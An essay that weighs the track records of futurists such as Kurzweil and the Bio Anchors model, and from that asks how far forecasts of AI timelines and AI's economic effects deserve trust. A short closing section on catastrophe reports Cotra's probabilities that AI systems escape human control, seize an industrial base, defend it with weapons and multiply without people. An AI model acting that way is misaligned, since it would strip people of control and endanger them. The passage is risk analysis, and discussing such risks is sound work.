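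Some people excuse Kurzweil's low score because his predictions were bold, but Luu makes the good point that a forecaster who is right only about his safe predictions deserves no credit for boldness. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly safe. The use of cochlear implants, for example, had grown slowly and steadily between 1999 and 2019, so that prediction only required the growth to continue. The 2020 graders gave their highest rating to a similarly safe prediction, that the human underclass would still be an issue.

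However, Luu sorted only the correct predictions into safe and bold, and his rules make correct bold predictions rare. Under those rules, one wrong claim makes a whole prediction wrong, and bold predictions usually make several claims, so a simple, cautious prediction is much more likely to be graded correct. A fairer test would grade each claim separately and give more weight to claims that seemed unlikely at the time. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading the book in high school and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. Similar notes from enough readers would show how likely the predictions seemed then.

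Forecasters who grade themselves today also have to choose how strictly to grade. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the annual *State of AI Report*, which makes predictions for the coming year and grades the previous year's. The report requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the latest grades were 2 correct, 5 partly correct and 3 wrong. That is 20 percent correct under strict grading, or 70 percent if the partly correct predictions count.

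### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky's main evidence that futurists did fine was a study of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of the genre, and he hired the firm Arb Research to grade predictions from their nonfiction. Arb searched 475 files, covering about a third of that nonfiction, and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Most of the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead.

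Asimov got about half of his predictions right. In 1964, for example, he correctly predicted that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. Clarke was right about as often, but Karnofsky found his correct predictions less impressive. Heinlein got about 35 percent right, including some safe predictions, such as that there would be no time travel.

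Luu thinks these scores are too high. Karnofsky excluded ambiguous predictions and near misses, whereas Luu would count a near miss as wrong. For example, with 40 hits, 40 misses and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's method gives 50 percent and Luu's gives 40. Luu also found that the items Arb had marked "unambiguously right" included a statement that something "may well" happen and a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport.

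Readers on LessWrong also disputed other grades. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that a continent-wide radar net, run by a "multiple electronic 'brain'", would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected that it was simply wrong. The two also disagreed about whether Heinlein's remark that interplanetary travel was waiting "C.O.D." (cash on delivery) meant cheap tickets for everyone or a large bill for governments.

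Luu concedes that the three writers still do significantly better than his own futurists after a correction for near misses, so strict grading is not the only reason his futurists look bad. The choice of writers may explain part of the gap, since readers are less likely to keep calling an author one of the greats if the author's future looks silly. Heinlein did clearly worse than the other two, and "fine" is a generous description of his record.

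### Wrong or early?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he is right about what will happen and only too early about when. This defense is harder for Kurzweil himself to make, because the purpose of his forecasts depended on getting the dates right. He explains in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that he began forecasting to time his inventions, because most inventors fail by bringing out a product too early or too late.

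Kurzweil's predictions might all come true ten years late, or they might all take twice as long as he expects. For the predictions he made in 1999 about 2009, the two patterns are indistinguishable, since both move the date to 2019. But the predictions he made that year about 2019 should come true by 2029 under the first pattern and by 2039 under the second. Most of his predictions describe changes that are permanent once they happen, so his score can hardly fall, and a rising score will not be enough to vindicate him.

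Nobody seems to have regraded the complete lists since 2020, but of the groups of predictions that can be checked, those about software have aged best. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed around 2020 that speech transcription, live captions in glasses and translation apps for ordinary conversation had become real in the previous few years. Kurzweil had also predicted that by 2019 people would talk to computerised assistants with personalities of their choosing, and that computers would make their own art and music. Luu rejected both predictions in 2022, but by 2026 such assistants and programs were in everyday use. The prediction about assistants would still fail strict grading, because Kurzweil said people would use them instead of keyboards.

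Kurzweil's predictions about chips and driverless cars have been less accurate. Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon in chips. Driverless cars exist, but they arrived later than he predicted and so far have spread less widely. He expected them on highways by 2009 and expected computers to do most of the driving by 2019. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that in 2026 the company Zoox still covered only a small part of San Francisco and was not really open to the public. Brooks also doesn't expect Zoox's larger rival, Waymo, to reach fifty American cities in 2027.

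In 2001, Kurzweil forecast unbounded life expectancy by 2011. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reports that he now thinks ageing could stop being a one-way process within about a decade. "Early" is the wrong word for this forecast, because 25 years later the goal is still about a decade away by his own estimate.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is still unresolved. In 1999 he predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029. According to TWiT, experts at a Stanford conference at the time expected it to take about a century. Kurzweil told Diamandis "I still predict 2029" in an interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*.

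Kurzweil's date no longer looks extreme. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report* also gives 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), without defining it. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters gave a median of 2050, but under a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. If Kurzweil turns out to be right, or even a few years out, the prediction will be the sort of bold hit that Luu could not find in his record, though it would add only one point to a score out of 59 or 147.

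Kurzweil's definition of AGI could lead to another dispute over grading. He told TWiT that AGI means matching "what an expert in every field can do". But in an interview quoted by ZME Science, he said AI would reach the level of the most skilled humans "in most respects" by 2029, and he allowed a few more years for skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

He has also named a more specific test, Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes randomised experiments in which judges took suitably prompted language models for human as often as they did real people. Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) reports that judges in a March 2025 test picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, and argues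 that AI has already reached human level. If it has, Kurzweil's date was too late. Rapaport (2026) describes continuing disagreement about whether language models have passed the test and whether passing it would show intelligence.

Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* explains that only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation can decide it, so the experiments so far don't count toward the bet, however well the models did. Play-money traders have given AI a 52 percent chance of passing the bet's version of the test by the end of 2029, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

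## What the argument implies for forecasts about AI

Karnofsky studied old predictions because he wanted to know how far to trust new ones. The economist Tyler Cowen had reacted to claims about AI's importance by asking how good past thinkers were at predicting the future. Karnofsky's answer, in his 2022 essay on futurists, has two premises:

- Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did acceptably with very little effort. They guessed casually, gave no probabilities and rarely weighed evidence.
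- Today's AI forecasters try much harder. Open Philanthropy's staff spent thousands of hours on their reports, considered counterarguments, practised judging their own confidence and stated probabilities.

Karnofsky concluded that people should take forecasts of transformative AI seriously, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought that even a forecasting record as poor as Heinlein's would be good enough to justify this.

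Luu rejects both premises. Besides objecting to the grades, he points out that Arb itself found the writers' predictions "usually very vague", with hardly any naming a date and a measurable result. A hit rate for vague predictions is poor support for precise ones. As for effort, Luu thinks probabilities help only if they come from understanding the data. Forecasters who add them after reaching a conclusion are only imitating good forecasting. Similarly, Bill Gates wrote notes all over a product specification, but doing the same would not give someone else his understanding of the product.

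Commenting on *Dan Luu* (Linch, 2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post that shared the essay, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that past forecasters' failures should barely change anyone's view of a careful analysis. He said a reader with enough background can judge directly whether the analysis is reasonable. Stein-Perlman said he hadn't read Luu's essay, and his point conflicts with only part of it, because Luu also inspected an AI forecast. Luu planned to assess current forecasters more fully in a later post, but it is unclear whether he published one.

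### How Bio Anchors turns computing into dates

Luu inspected Bio Anchors, a forecast Ajeya Cotra drafted at Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra wanted to know when somebody could afford enough computation to train a transformative AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Ajeya Cotra first estimated how much computation a human brain does, and then how much it would take to train a neural network of similar power with 2020 methods. Nobody knew how closely training would resemble biology, so she weighted several anchors, ranging from the computation a brain does in one lifetime to all the computation that animals' nervous systems did during evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she also reserved 10 percent of the weight in case every anchor was far too low.

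She then projected how much computation a developer could use in each year:

effective computation = spending × computation per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* calculated the chance of transformative AI by a given year as the probability that training it would take less computation than a developer could afford that year. Her central estimates were a 10 percent chance by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052, but she warned that she had not pinned down many of the inputs.

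### Luu's charge and the reply

Luu objected mainly to the figures for computation per dollar. If hardware stopped improving in 2025, Cotra's model would still give a 34 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. With unlimited free computation it would give 88 percent, close to the maximum of 90 percent, since Cotra held back 10 percent. She expected computation per dollar to improve about a millionfold and considered ten-thousandfold conservative. Luu saw no good reason for either number and noted that Cotra was not an expert on chips. He thought a plain guess of 80 percent would be more honest than the same figure from a model that depended on a guess.

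A commenter on LessWrong, who disclosed being married to Cotra, replied that Luu had exaggerated the importance of hardware prices, and that uncertainty about how much computation training would take mattered far more. The commenter said that moving the chance from 34 to 78 percent takes about a ten-million-fold change in hardware prices, and that this change has much less effect on the forecast for the next 10 or 20 years. The commenter also said the estimates weren't arbitrary, since physics limits the high end and ordinary extrapolation limits the low end.

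The commenter also pointed out an error in Luu's claim that a sixfold improvement in hardware raised the chance from 34 to 52 percent. The improvement was actually more than 800-fold. Luu corrected the essay and called the error "fairly major", but he thought his conclusion still held.

Luu accuses Cotra of guesswork and Karnofsky of rounding up, but he does not accuse either of panacea thinking. Bio Anchors comes closest to that error in its definition of transformative AI, which Cotra describes in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. Growth depends on much more than computation, yet the model predicts when this change will happen from computation alone. Karnofsky listed the assumption that computing power is the bottleneck as a reason the predicted dates might be too early.

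### What happened to the model

Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices have been close so far, although five years of data can't test a guess about prices over most of a century. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of its inputs with data from 2020 to 2025.

Her large error was underestimating progress in algorithms. She expected them to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the gain was about 200 percent. She had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68 percent a year. She then lowered that figure because she thought progress on a transformative system would be slower, which made AI look further away.

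Together with smaller errors, this meant effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander says that, in the model, it had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude. That takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

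Alexander calls the original date twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with current forecasts. Transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, has not yet arrived, so nobody can check the date against what happened. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* also objects that estimating the computation AI would need was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, but acknowledges that this may have been luck.

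Luu was therefore right that one guessed input could spoil the result, but he picked the wrong one. The right one was algorithms, which Cotra had said she spent the least time on. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose critique Luu used, had also mentioned this weakness in passing. Inspecting the forecast did identify the weak input, but it couldn't show whether the guess was too high or too low.

Karnofsky never claimed much precision. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary of the method on Cold Takes, he called it the best available but less trustworthy than simpler forecasts. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard and said he used the model only to set bounds. The early bound now looks weak, since the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

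Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 in 2022 and has kept grading her predictions, a habit Luu found in good predictors. In January 2026, she reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated AI's progress on almost every benchmark in 2025 and badly underestimated revenue. She had predicted that the leading companies would reach about $17 billion a year, but they reached $30.5 billion. A month later, she wrote there in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her new forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

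Newer models mostly estimate when AI research will be automated, and they still depend on uncertain inputs that forecasters have to choose. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is one example. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) identifies "huge weaknesses" in its forecasters' earlier method, which relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. It was unclear what length would show that AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would.

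### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Panacea thinking concerns what AI will do once people have it. Three different claims are common here:

- AI will become very capable.
- AI will be useful in most fields.
- AI will solve problems without other scarce inputs, such as land, materials, time or public consent.

Only the claim about scarce inputs is panacea thinking. A person can accept the other two claims and still expect AI to leave many problems unsolved. Luu thinks Google's staff were right in 2012 to want a very large bet on deep learning.

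The distinction helps in judging bold statements like one from Gates, whose early forecasts Luu admired. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We won't need humans for most things in 10 years with AI", though the think tank itself expects much more modest effects. Gates may be wrong about the date or about how capable AI will be. But he said only "most things", and an economy that needs few workers could still need land and energy.

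AI's capabilities and its use can also advance at very different speeds. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives even odds that AI will take less than four years to go from doing 90 percent of knowledge jobs to surpassing the top human geniuses in most fields. He expects the economy to take longer than that to absorb the earlier systems.

### What the evidence from 2026 supports

The evidence that AI is highly capable is now very strong. In May 2026, Aaronson reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, a central question in geometry since 1946.

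Mathematics suits AI unusually well. A proof requires little besides thought, and a computer can check it once someone has written it in a suitable formal language. Few other jobs have so few bottlenecks. Within software, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly predicts the strongest short-term results on large tasks that are easy to check. Even in mathematics, a proof may not give people everything they want. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen asked what people could learn about quantum information from an OpenAI proof and what else its techniques could prove, and answered, "I have no idea."

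Evidence of usefulness across the economy is weaker. According to ITIF, American output per hour of work grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 but has grown by an average of only 1.6 percent a year since. In December 2025 the think tank wrote that AI would help with this slow growth "if we are lucky". In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports a more optimistic view, based on a doubling of productivity growth in 2025. On this view, productivity follows a J-curve because companies spend years reorganising around a new technology before they see much benefit.

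Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors, so a slow start would not refute the claim that AI will be useful in most fields, though it would be evidence against forecasts that AI's capabilities would raise output immediately.

Scarce inputs still matter, and for now AI is making some of them scarcer. In a 1990 passage that Luu quotes, Kurzweil wrote that computing "uses almost no natural resources" and insignificant amounts of electricity. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion in 2025 to chips, power grids and specialised labour. Their demand has pushed up prices, including for consumer electronics.

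### Can AI supply what is missing?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Developers may improve their models quickly, but making useful products takes longer, and organisations and laws change more slowly still. Rinehart (2026) drew on the same history in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee.

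*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a more exact definition of a bottleneck, from the economist Pascual Restrepo. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated at any finite cost, human labour keeps a role however much computation becomes available.

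*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that human checking will be the last bottleneck. On this argument, even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent that people must do will prevent runaway growth. By Amdahl's law, a bottleneck does rule out unlimited gains, but a job in which 1 percent of the original work stays at its old speed can still go almost a hundred times faster.

The best reason to expect more from AI than from earlier computers is that AI may supply the missing labour and research itself. Computers could not fix the housing shortage in Luu's example because they could not do a builder's job. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that in every major sector, removing all the people has always stopped all output, however good the machines were. She expects that within a couple of years AI will be able to keep AI research going without people, and that a few years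 later it will do the research better without people than with them. After that, she expects AI to take over the production of AI, including chip factories and power plants.

Cotra's argument avoids panacea thinking because she explains where the labour will come from, but it could still fail at particular steps. She writes that once AI can learn physical skills quickly, automating production will mainly require deploying it in enough places and building enough machinery for it to control. Doing enough of both could require years of mining, construction and permits.

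Growth models cannot settle the matter yet. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys them and finds their results "radically assumption-sensitive". One open question is how AI will improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that if progress comes less from scale and more from better algorithms or self-improvement, economic inputs can grow more slowly than capabilities.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a position between the two sides in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists what intelligence alone can't overcome, including slow experiments, missing data, human institutions and the laws of physics. Because of these limits, he predicts a roughly tenfold acceleration rather than an instant transformation, with AI compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He also expects intelligence to find ways around many of the limits over time, which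 is a riskier claim. Kurzweil said something similar about paradigm shifts, and in both cases the argument is only as good as the specific workaround the forecaster can describe.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

A forecaster can make the same mistake about danger, as Ehrlich did about famine. Someone who assumes that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do any harm it chose, without needing equipment, energy or time, is treating the power of intelligence as unlimited.

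But a forecast of catastrophe need not assume this. In January 2026 Cotra put the chance that people would permanently lose control of some AI systems by the end of the year at 0.5 percent. On Planned Obsolescence she wrote that such systems might acquire an industrial base and defend it with advanced weapons. She put the chance of AI that could survive and multiply without people at 2.5 percent, and considered what it would need, including the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that manufacturers then produced. Her numbers may be wrong, but a critic can dispute each input.

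Bottlenecks also limit a technology's harms less than its benefits. A hospital needs staff, drugs and electricity to run, but an attacker can close it by cutting off the electricity alone. A poor forecasting record isn't a reason to worry less, either. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that people who noticed the flaws in Bio Anchors often concluded that they could stop worrying, but the model's largest error was that it predicted slower progress than actually occurred.
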